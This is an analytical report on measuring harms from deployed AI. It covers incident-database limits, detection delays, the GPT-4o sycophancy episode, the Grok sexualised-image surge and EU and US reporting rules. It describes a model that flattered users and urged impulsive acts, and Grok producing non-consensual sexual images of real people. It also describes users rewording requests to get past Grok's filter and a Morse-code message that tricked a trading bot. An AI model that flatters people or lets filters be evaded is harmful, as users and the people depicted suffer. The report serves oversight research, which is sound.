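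But the monitor counts some events more than once. It adds articles to an event for four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event, so a death in March and the resulting lawsuit in June can count twice. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm and found 77 entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

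The automatic labels can also be odd. On 1 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gave the label "incident" to the AISI test in which GPT-6 models broke into a simulated network, although the test harmed nobody. The same entry mentioned a real breach of Canadian government networks, which also had its own entry that day. In March, the monitor called one Chinese event an incident, and the machine-written reason was that an AI system had reduced fraud.

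In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) cleaned and merged the records of both databases and a third, the AIAAIC Repository. This left 9,001 incidents between 2016 and September 2026, 6,129 of which came only from the OECD's monitor. They therefore seem to have removed at least a third of the monitor's incidents, as duplicates or because no harm had occurred.

Incident counts depend on what editors treat as one incident. In the AI Incident Database, Discord's wrongful ban of more than 8,000 users is a single incident, and so is one fake video of a Kosovan politician. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to count a recurring failure, or one model's harm to many people, as an unsolved question.

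### The figures since January 2026

Newer figures are higher still. Atherton (2025), in the AI Incident Database's quarterly *AI Incident Roundup*, listed 101 new entries for August to October 2025. The February 2026 roundup listed 108 for November to January, and Atherton's August 2026 roundup listed 148 for May to July.

These are the dates when editors added the entries, not when the harm occurred. Of the first 122 entries in the May–July batch, only about a third describe events from those three months. At least 37 describe events from 2025, enough to raise that year's total of 362 by a tenth. Editors have had longer to find older incidents, so a fair comparison between two years would count each year's incidents after the same delay.

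The batch also reflects what the editors chose to look for. After reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press there and worked backwards. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

The OECD's monitor is also growing faster. It listed about 14,030 incidents and hazards on 20 March 2026, 16,358 in mid-July and 19,533 at the start of December. That is about 615 new entries a month until mid-July and about 685 a month after that. If hazards still make up 37% of entries, the monitor now adds roughly 430 incidents a month, about the same as its January peak. Some of those may be old events, because the OECD changed its method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying earlier events.

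### Separating use, harm and reporting

A count of incidents combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

The first two come from the risk formula, and the reporting rate is the chance that a harm ends up in the database. To compare two years, we divide one year's equation by the other's:

change in harm rate = change in recorded incidents / (change in exposure × change in reporting rate)

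Each change here is written as a ratio, so a 55% rise is 1.55. Suppose recorded incidents rise by 55% while use doubles and the reporting rate stays the same. The harm rate per use has then changed by a factor of 1.55 / 2, or about 0.78, which is a fall of about 22%. This result depends heavily on the reporting rate, as the table shows.

| Reporting rate | Harm rate, if recorded incidents rise 55% and use doubles |
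|---|---|
| Doubles | Falls 61% |
| Rises by a quarter | Falls 38% |
| Stays the same | Falls 22% |
| Falls by 22% | Stays the same |
| Halves | Rises 55% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Atherton says in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny, which would mean the reporting rate has gone up. But the rate could also have gone down, because the hundredth deepfake scam is less newsworthy than the first, and a database that depends on a small group of contributors can't record ten times as many incidents just because ten times as many occur.

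Exposure is also uncertain. According to the user numbers that Mengesha and colleagues collected, ChatGPT's average weekly audience grew about 2.6-fold between 2024 and 2025. If exposure grew at the same rate and the reporting rate stayed constant, the harm rate would have fallen by 40%. But the AI Incident Database also includes robotaxis, police face recognition and fake videos, and ChatGPT's audience is a poor measure of how much people use those. It makes more sense to apply the equation to one kind of system at a time.

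Comparing the two databases doesn't reveal what share of AI incidents get reported. The total number of incidents can be estimated from the overlap between two lists only if being on one list doesn't affect an incident's chance of being on the other, and these databases draw on much of the same news. Both also miss harms that journalists ignore.

Surveys don't depend on journalists. In one that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in 2024 and 8% did in 2025, but among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that incidents became more common within affected organisations. The figures don't show how much more those organisations were using AI, and they leave out harm to people elsewhere.

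### Classifying trends one harm at a time

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to apply the equation to particular harms. The analyst begins with a precise question that states who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and exposure separately for two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement, such as the crash reports that companies must file. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts, and abandons the estimate if the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest.

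Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm rate, and the two trends together put the question in one of four categories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm rate falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence can't establish either trend, the question is "unclassifiable".

In their main example, they estimate how many conversations a year US users have with chatbots seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encourages it or fails to discourage it. They start with OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and apply it to all the main chatbots. This gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimate that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

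Exposure tripled while harm rose by a factor of about 1.7, so the harm rate fell by a little under half. The category is "mitigating", even though the estimated number of bad responses grew by 1.6 million. With rough allowances for error, the method assigns probabilities of 59% to "mitigating", 10% to "escalating" and 32% to "unclassifiable".

The estimate of how often chatbots respond badly is the weak point. Mengesha and colleagues assume a rate of 60% until July 2025, then 20%, then 8% from October. These figures come from OpenAI's tests of its own models on deliberately difficult conversations, so the totals in the millions are probably too high. The entire fall in the harm rate occurred in the last five months of 2025, when GPT-5 replaced an older model. If other companies' chatbots didn't improve at the same time, the fall was smaller.

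Incident databases contributed little to this result. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. A language model estimated that the 2024 entries described two harms and the 2025 entries between 10,014 and 110,025. The 2025 total was much larger because a few entries covered whole groups of users. The estimate in the millions was possible only because OpenAI had published a rate from its own traffic.

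Mengesha and colleagues could not classify deliberate attacks such as cyberattacks and deepfake scams at all, because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed ones usually go unreported. This excludes much of what the databases contain. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) reports that malicious actors were the largest category in a version of MIT's data, with 567 of 1,498 incidents.

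The method also assumes that reporting bias is the same in both periods and so cancels out. A change in how a database works, as happened with the OECD's in November 2024, breaks that assumption. Because the method compares only two periods, it can also miss a harm that rises and falls within one of them.

### What a share of coverage can reveal

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of media coverage over time. Some shares increase, some decline and others fluctuate.

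If journalists start reporting twice as much of every kind of harm, the count for each theme doubles but its share of the total stays the same. A rising share therefore shows that a theme is growing faster than the others in the news. This can happen without a matching rise in harm if reporters become especially interested in one theme, such as children's use of chatbots.

A harm's share of recorded incidents can't show whether the harm is growing or shrinking. If malfunctions account for 30 of 100 incidents in one year and 60 of 300 in the next, their share falls from 30% to 20% even though their number doubles. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. The number of these incidents may have fallen, but their share could also have fallen because deepfake incidents increased. Systems that generate video,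 voice or images now account for around half of the incidents in the initiative's data.

Trends also depend on how incidents are categorized. Booth reports that incidents of AI-generated misinformation decreased in 2025, while those involving malicious actors had risen eightfold since 2022. The taxonomy puts deliberate disinformation under malicious actors, so someone who looked only at the misinformation category could miss a rise in deliberate falsehoods and conclude that AI-generated falsehoods were declining overall.

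The OECD's monitor also shows that AI incidents have fallen as a percentage of all AI news. This might suggest a falling harm rate if AI use and AI news grew together, but much AI news is about investment, new products and politics. A stock-market boom could therefore halve the percentage even if the harm rate stayed the same. In March the OECD called the tool an "automated monitor of incidents and hazards from public sources", but by December it was using the term "media discourse monitor", which seems more accurate.

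### Rating how severe the harm was

A count gives a fatal crash and a misread name at a graduation ceremony the same weight. To correct for this, MIT's tracker also rates severity. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the process, which uses a language model in two steps. The model first summarises the reports of an incident, identifies the harms and classifies the risk. It is then given only a structured list of those harms and rates how severe each was. Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the original articles had been distorting the ratings.

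The MIT AI Risk Initiative's harm taxonomy uses a severity scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The original version covered ten kinds of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and damage to democratic norms, and the current one covers 13. The scores only rank incidents, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Mylius also doesn't claim that a 3 for privacy is equivalent to a 3 for physical harm. Adding up the scores would therefore not give the severity term in the risk formula.

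In early spot checks, the tool's rating may have differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents, and a few ratings were much further off. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But the initiative describes the supporting article as forthcoming, and still says on its main page that nobody has completed a systematic validation study. Until the results are published, it is reasonable to use the ratings to find serious incidents, but any trend based on them is doubtful.

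As with graders of conversations, a few false positives can outnumber the rare severe cases, so if a newer model made fewer of these mistakes, the number of severe incidents would appear to fall. The tracker's developers could avoid this by rating the whole collection again whenever they change the model, which is practical because automated classification is cheap.

Even perfect ratings would describe only recorded incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that toxic and malicious content has become more severe over the past seven years, with fewer "negligible" ratings each year. The content may have got worse, or journalists and editors may have stopped recording minor cases.

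### What counts catch, and what they miss

The best argument for incident databases is that they include harms nobody planned to measure. In the May–July batch, scammers used fake images of lost dogs to get owners to pay for veterinary treatment, and an image of an escaped wolf misled the authorities searching for it in South Korea. Somebody reportedly used a message in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to Grok send them $200,000 in digital tokens. A monitor with a fixed list of harms would probably have had no category for any of these.

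Databases can also cover systems whose developers don't monitor them or don't publish what they find. According to Booth, more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. Companies rarely report incidents voluntarily, and most legal duties to report apply only to the most serious cases. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had disclosed fewer than 2% of the incidents in those reports.

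A single entry can show that a kind of harm is possible, and developers can then measure how often it happens. This use of the databases works even if the reporting rate changes. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents, so unplanned reports matter even when a company already monitors its own systems.

Harm spread thinly over many people is much less likely to appear in an incident database than a robotaxi crash is. Somebody must first notice the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and tell someone who will publish it. The database's editors must then find the report and decide that it meets their definition. If each of these six steps has a 90% chance of success, as might be true of a robotaxi crash, about 53% of cases are listed. With a 50% chance at each step, the share falls below 2%.

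One entry in the May–July batch concerns a Canadian woman who lost $14,000 to a deepfake cryptocurrency scam. If a chatbot gave a million people slightly wrong tax advice that cost each of them $5, the total loss would be $5 million, but most would never notice and the databases might contain no record of it. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. No single victim has the money to pursue a case, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

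A very common harm can add little to an incident count, even when it is widely known. Booth cites an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour around the start of 2026. At that rate, the number of images produced in about three minutes would equal the number of incidents the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025, yet the whole episode could reasonably count as one incident. For harms this widespread, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys that ask people whether they have been affected, along with data from the companies.

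## Why do fast-moving risks outrun monitoring?

An incident database often lists a harm months after it happened, and every other kind of monitoring has a delay too. If a risk keeps growing during the delay, it will be higher when somebody finally acts than it was when the rise began. The total delay T has five parts:

T = wait for the next measurement + time to gather enough cases + labelling + decision + fix

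If the risk doubles every d months, it grows during the delay by a factor of

growth = 2^(T/d)

Suppose a developer measures a harm every three months and needs another month to analyse the results and respond. If the risk doubles every four months and starts rising just after a measurement, it will have doubled by the time anyone acts. On average, the rise will start halfway between two measurements, so the average delay is two and a half months, during which the risk grows by about 54%. AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for models' cyber capabilities, so four months is plausible, although capability is only one part of risk.

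| Risk doubles every | Growth in 5 days | Growth in 1 month | Growth in 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | ×1.01 | ×1.06 | ×1.26 |
| 4 months | ×1.03 | ×1.19 | ×2 |
| Month | ×1.12 | ×2 | ×16 |
| Week | ×1.64 | ×20 | ×170,000 |

The harm would never reach the last figure, because it would run out of new attackers or victims long before then. The formula describes only the early part of a rise, when a response helps most.

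To keep growth in risk below a factor of g, the total delay must therefore be less than d × log₂(g), where d is the doubling time. If the risk doubles every four months and the developer will accept a 20% increase, the five parts of the delay can total only about a month. In the example, measuring continuously would remove the three-month wait and cut the worst-case growth from 100% to 19%. Halving the month spent on analysis and response would cut it only to 83%.

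Participants in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues described how several of these parts get longer in practice. Some asked how often to measure, and whether a schedule or an event should trigger measurement. Others lacked a baseline, or a threshold for acting on a change. One complained that an organisation can take months to approve a study involving people, even one exempt from full review. Correct labels often arrive late or never, according to a paper in the same review.

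Rao and colleagues also list the difficulty of scaling up human review when a product gains users quickly. This is an obstacle if people have to catch every serious case or step in while an agent is working. It matters much less for estimating a harm rate, because the precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of users. A developer with 100 million users needs to label about as many conversations as one with a million.

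Rapid change also makes it harder to agree on methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says there is no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of the most advanced models because of this rapid change. The paper leaves monitoring out of its survey to keep the scope manageable.

### Speed against certainty

A developer can try to react sooner by looking at shorter periods, but shorter periods contain fewer cases. Suppose a developer grades 2,000 random conversations a day with a perfect grader, and the harm rate has long been 0.1%. The alarm goes off when a period contains so many harmful conversations that, at the usual rate, there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing that many or more.

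| Period | Harmful cases expected | Cases needed for an alarm | Rise that one period detects four times out of five | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 2 | 6 | About fourfold | 6 |
| Week | 14 | 21 | 77% | 2.5 |
| 30 days | 60 | 74 | 35% | 0.5 |

If a new jailbreak makes the harm rate five times as high overnight, the daily count will probably set off the alarm within a day, while a developer who checks only at the end of each month may not find out for weeks. But if the rate rises by half and stays there, the daily alarm goes off about one day in 12, compared with one day in 60 when nothing has changed, so it would be hard to tell from the alarms that anything was wrong. The monthly count would detect the same rise 96% of the time.

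A developer can use both a daily alarm and a monthly count. Raising the daily alarm's threshold from six cases to eight reduces false alarms to about one every two and a half years, and the alarm still detects a fivefold jump on the first day 78% of the time. The monthly count can then detect slower rises. Neither helps much with a harm that occurs once in a million conversations, because a developer checking 2,000 conversations a day would take over a year, on average, to find one case.

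### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in 10,000 of them received seriously harmful encouragement, that would be 50,000 people, though OpenAI gave no estimate of the real number.

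There had been a warning before the release.

| Evidence before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI gave more weight to the tests and the trial than to the testers' doubts, and later said this was a mistake. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and research on related problems such as emotional reliance was under way, but nobody had turned this work into a test that an update had to pass.

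The trial was also poorly suited to finding this fault. As part of the update, OpenAI had begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it judged the trial partly by the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to please people will score well on such ratings. OpenAI believes that training on the ratings helped weaken the training signal that had held sycophancy in check. It also suspects that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined to cause the problem.

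OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to partly fix the problem. It began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) confirms that free users had the old version back by 29 April and that paying users were due to get it later that day.

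The episode lasted about five days, so a quarterly test on a randomly chosen day would have had roughly a 5% chance of falling within it. The doubling-time formula doesn't apply here because this was a sudden jump rather than steady growth. The total extra harm is the extra harm per day multiplied by the days of delay, so halving the delay halves the total.

### The Grok images of January 2026

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. A user can reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok posts the result in the same thread. Musk announced a new image-editing feature on 24 December 2025, according to the timeline in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Requests to undress women and girls took off between 28 and 31 December.

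Because the images were public, outsiders could count them. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) used a Google model to label 20,000 images and checked 100 of them by hand. Checking 100 images can confirm a share near one half only to within about 10 percentage points. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a 24-hour count by the researcher Genevieve Oh.

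The largest analysis was by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They used one model to find images of women and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then reviewed a selection by hand. The article also describes a random sample collected by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign and research group.

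| Count | Images examined | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Oh | One day's posts | 5–6 January | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1–7 January | At least 41% showed sexualised women |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | 65% showed sexualised men, women or children |

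The percentages differ largely because the studies used different definitions. Conger and colleagues counted only women and meant their figure to be conservative, while the CCDH included everyone and treated swimwear as sexual. None of these methods could establish whether the people shown had consented. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows how the CCDH extrapolated from 12,995 sexualised images in a sample of 20,000 to about 3 million among 4.6 million. Its estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children rests on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

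The most reliable figure is the total number of images Grok posted, which rose 14-fold, from 311,762 in the nine days before 31 December to more than 4.4 million in the next nine. The article estimates that at least 1.8 million of the later images were sexualised images of women. Even if all the earlier images had been sexualised images of women, the number of such images would have risen nearly sixfold. A rise in exposure alone could explain this surge, so the *share* of such images may hardly have changed, and a monitor that tracked only the harm rate could have missed the surge.

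Most of the delay here came after measurement. Bouchaud collected the data on 2 January and AI Forensics published the results on 5 January. That day Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain itself (Ofcom, 2026). X limited image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January, depending on the source, and announced on 14 January that it had blocked all users from using Grok's account to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues' estimate works out at about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, which would mean some 600,000 in the three days from AI Forensics' report to 8 January.

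| | GPT-4o update | Grok images on X |
|---|---|---|
| Change reaches users | 24–25 April 2025 | 24 December 2025 |
| Problem becomes clear | 27 April | 28–31 December |
| First countermeasure | 27 April | 8 or 9 January 2026 |
| Main fix | 28–29 April | 14 January |
| Total | About 5 days | 3 weeks |

Official responses took far longer. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January and was still publishing updates on it in October (*Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, 2026). Vergnolle notes that an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in December, 11 months after the surge (*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026).

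The restrictions on X had an effect. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. The mix of users had also changed, with verified accounts going from 22% of image generations to nearly all of them. X's restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make far more explicit images in private. Outsiders can't tell how much of the abuse moved there.

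Some of it also stayed on X. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. They were able to analyse 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image. In 1,526 of these (3%), a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. Nine users made a fifth of those requests. This is probably the most careful of the Grok counts, but it came out in November, about eight months after its data ended.

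### New models, changed graders and unlisted harms

The Grok figures are 65% for early January, under 10% for the middle of the month and 3% by March. The first two, both from AI Forensics, are good evidence of a fall in abuse because they use the same measure. The 3% uses a much narrower definition, so it can't be compared with the 65% to show that abuse fell by 95%.

Changing the grader can have the same effect even when the definition stays the same. Fontana and colleagues' grader, an open-weight model, flagged 2,643 conversations, or 5.3%. One person then read all of them and confirmed 1,526. A monitor that reported the raw flags at first and added human review later would have shown a 42% fall with no change in abuse.

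New models cause a different problem, because developers have to relearn how much a harm rate normally varies. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, one every ten weeks or so, all under the same product name. At that pace, a developer who needs eight weeks of data for a good baseline has only about two weeks to use it before the next update. The developer can still compare the product's harm rate across versions, but can't easily tell how large a change would be unusual for the new one.

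Outside auditors may not know which version they should be testing, as with ChatGPT-5.2 in NewsGuard's May 2026 audit. An older version can be the right one to test if most people still use it, but NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives no information on whether they did. A chatbot that got worse in early February could also have gone unreported for four months, because the previous round was in January and NewsGuard did not publish the May round until 8 June.

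A fixed list of harms leaves out any harm that nobody thought to include, as the missing sycophancy test shows. It can also miss harms when users change their wording. After X's announcement, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, according to Conger and colleagues. In Fontana and colleagues' data from the following weeks, only 5% of the confirmed cases involved a change into swimwear, while 54% involved a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny or maid costume. A monitor that searched for the word "bikini" would have made the problem look almost solved.

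### Models that send no data back

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update in about a day because ChatGPT's users all reached the model through OpenAI's own servers. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that these models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The developer can't measure the harm rate because it doesn't see conversations on other people's computers. The last part of the delay, the fix, may never end for copies that people have already downloaded. If a corrected version does half as much harm but only 20% of use switches to it, total harm falls by just 10%.

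Another participant pointed out that people can retrain open-weight models to produce child sexual abuse material, and that many organisations don't monitor for this. Companies that run these models for customers could measure harm in their own traffic, but no single organisation sees all the traffic. Developers may also have little reason to fund the continuing work of reviewing how others use a model after its release.

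Outsiders can still look for traces of misuse. Fontana and colleagues cite research that found many models for making non-consensual images of people on the sharing sites Hugging Face and Civitai, and another study of which models people on the forum 4chan use for this purpose. Such work can show that a kind of misuse exists and which models people prefer for it, but it can't give a harm rate because nobody knows how many images people make in private. If the number of posted images doubles, people may be making twice as many or just sharing more of them. Finding problems before release therefore matters much more for open-weight models, and this includes problems that appear only after someone retrains the model.

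### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The case is strongest for running an old grader alongside its replacement, although this doesn't detect anything sooner. Suppose the old grader flagged 0.30% of conversations in June and the new one flags 0.45% in July, an apparent rise of 50%. If the old grader flags 0.32% of the same July sample, the comparable rise is only about 7%, and the rest comes from the change of grader. Running old and new versions together has already prevented mistakes when other parts of a measurement changed, such as OpenAI's simulation and Artificial Analysis' question set. The old grader has to remain available, which is easier if it is an open-weight model that the developer runs itself, as Fontana and colleagues did.

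Open-ended searches have found some new harms. Bouchaud collected Grok's images without filtering by content, and so found Nazi symbols and Islamic State propaganda as well as sexualised pictures. Anthropic used Clio to uncover a spam network, and OpenAI's audit found calculator hacking in a replay of an old release. But these are only the successes. Nobody has shown what share of new harms such a search would find, and it is likely to do worst on rare ones.

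There is less evidence for measuring after every release. OpenAI was watching closely when it released the GPT-4o update and noticed the problem within three days, but a great many users could see this fault for themselves. Checking Grok's images in the days after the editing feature appeared would have taken little effort and might have caught the abuse before the surge, though that is easy to say in hindsight. Measurements tied to releases can't replace a regular schedule, because rates also change between releases, as Williams and colleagues found.

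The evidence for early indicators is the weakest, because people have mostly identified them in hindsight. The expert testers were right about GPT-4o, but OpenAI hasn't said how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless. If one update in 20 is bad, and testers object to every bad one and to 30% of the good ones, only 15% of their objections will concern a bad update. It may still be worth listening to them, since delaying an update for a week does little harm compared with releasing a harmful one to 500 million people. The number of images Grok posted is another possible early indicator. X could have counted them without a grader, and a 14-fold rise is obvious without a statistical test. A harmless feature can become popular just as quickly, so a jump like this is a reason to check a sample of the images but doesn't prove harm.

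OpenAI promised several changes after the GPT-4o episode, including testing for sycophancy, running early trials with volunteers and blocking releases over concerns it can't quantify. Its account gives no evidence that these changes work, and the unforeseen rise in GPT-5.4 replies encouraging emotional dependence suggests that similar problems still get past its checks.

None of these remedies speeds up the decision to act, which took up much of the delay in the Grok case. A developer could set a rule in advance, for example that if there are 21 harmful cases in a week, it will switch the feature off until someone has read them. The rule would be hardest to follow when the feature is popular. On 6 January, at the height of the surge, X's head of product announced that the site had just had the highest engagement in its history.

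## Who must monitor deployed systems, and who can see the results?

Outsiders could count Grok's images only because Grok posted them in public. The evidence of most other harms is split between organisations that don't share it. When an online shop's assistant wrongly refuses refunds, the company that developed the underlying model may process every conversation, but it doesn't know the shop's refund policy. The shop knows the policy and can find the mistakes, but it can't tell whether other shops using the same model have the same problem. A consumer protection office may receive complaints about 20 shops without knowing which model each shop uses.

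Ziosi and colleagues sort the information that exists after release into three kinds. Integration data cover where companies use a model, by sector, country and type of product. Application data cover how people use those products. Impact data cover the resulting harm and wider effects. According to *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an analysis for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, developers and cloud companies know which businesses use a model, and those businesses know what happens in their own products. The effects fall on users of the product and on people who may never have used it.

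These three kinds of information correspond roughly to exposure, harm rate and severity in the risk formula. Since different parties hold them, nobody can calculate the risk level of a widely used model. Hospitals, police and journalists see some of the harm, but they often don't know that an AI system contributed to it.

The parties share little of this information. Rao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that developers don't know how people use their models unless the businesses in between tell them. Those businesses don't see all AI use either, because employees also use AI on personal accounts. Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers often have to reconstruct even basic usage figures from surveys and public registers. Participants in the NIST workshops asked several times who should do the monitoring, and Rao and colleagues list this as an open question.

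### What the law requires

The main rules in the EU and the US give part of the answer.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | How often | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Collect and analyse data on performance in use, following a written plan | Throughout the system's life, with no set interval | Regulators, through the technical documentation |
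| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents | Within 2, 10 or 15 days | National authorities or the EU's AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most powerful general-purpose models | Monitor models after release and report on their risks | At least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions | The AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; the public sees the framework |
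| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI | Check for poor performance and adverse effects | Periodically, with no set interval | The agency and the White House budget office |

None of these rules requires anyone to publish a harm rate.

The AI Act's "high-risk" category mainly covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because it sometimes gives dangerous advice, so Articles 72 and 73 don't apply to most of the conversations that OpenAI and Anthropic have studied.

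It is also unclear when Articles 72 and 73 take practical effect. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. But the postponement covers only three sections of the Act, which don't include Articles 72 and 73. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the general starting date, 2 August 2026, didn't change. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, lists both articles as in force since that date for AI in regulated products and describes this as bringing the duties forward.

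The articles probably bind very few companies yet, because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those the EU postponed. Systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin will also be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in 2026 and never significantly changes its design could apparently avoid both duties permanently. Systems for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

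Providers largely decide what to monitor. The EU had planned a binding template for the monitoring plan, but the Official Journal text replaces it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The stated reason is to let each provider fit the plan to its own organisation. That makes sense for products as different as a scanner and a hiring tool, but two providers of the same kind of product may then measure harm in ways that can't be compared.

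Article 73 sets more specific rules for reporting serious incidents. According to DLA Piper (2025), these are incidents that lead to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The firm adds that industry has criticised many of these terms as vague. *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives a provider 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if critical infrastructure is disrupted. The authority then has seven days to act. The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but it was still collecting comments on a draft that November.

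Even if everyone meets these deadlines, 22 days can pass between a provider learning of an ordinary serious incident and an authority acting on it. If the same deadlines had applied to Grok from 28 December, the 22 days would have ended on 19 January, five days after X's main fix. Article 73 also requires providers to report individual serious incidents, not changes in error rates. If a system that grades exams got 1% of results badly wrong one year and 3% the next, the provider would have nothing to report unless one of those errors counted as a serious incident. When a provider does report, it doesn't have to say how many times people used the system, so the authority can't calculate the rate of incidents.

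The main instrument for general-purpose models is the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Code's reporting deadlines are similar to those in Article 73, with an additional deadline of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model. Signatories then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident being resolved. Ziosi and colleagues note that the Code lets companies express a risk in several ways, from a probability range to a single word such as "moderate". A company could therefore describe a risk as "moderate" both before and after the harm rate rises by half.

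Under the amended Act, the AI Office supervises products whose maker also developed the model, such as ChatGPT, and AI built into very large online platforms, such as Grok on X. It can inspect premises, demand access to a system and order a company to keep data. A national authority that suspects a problem with one of these products can ask the AI Office to step in, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

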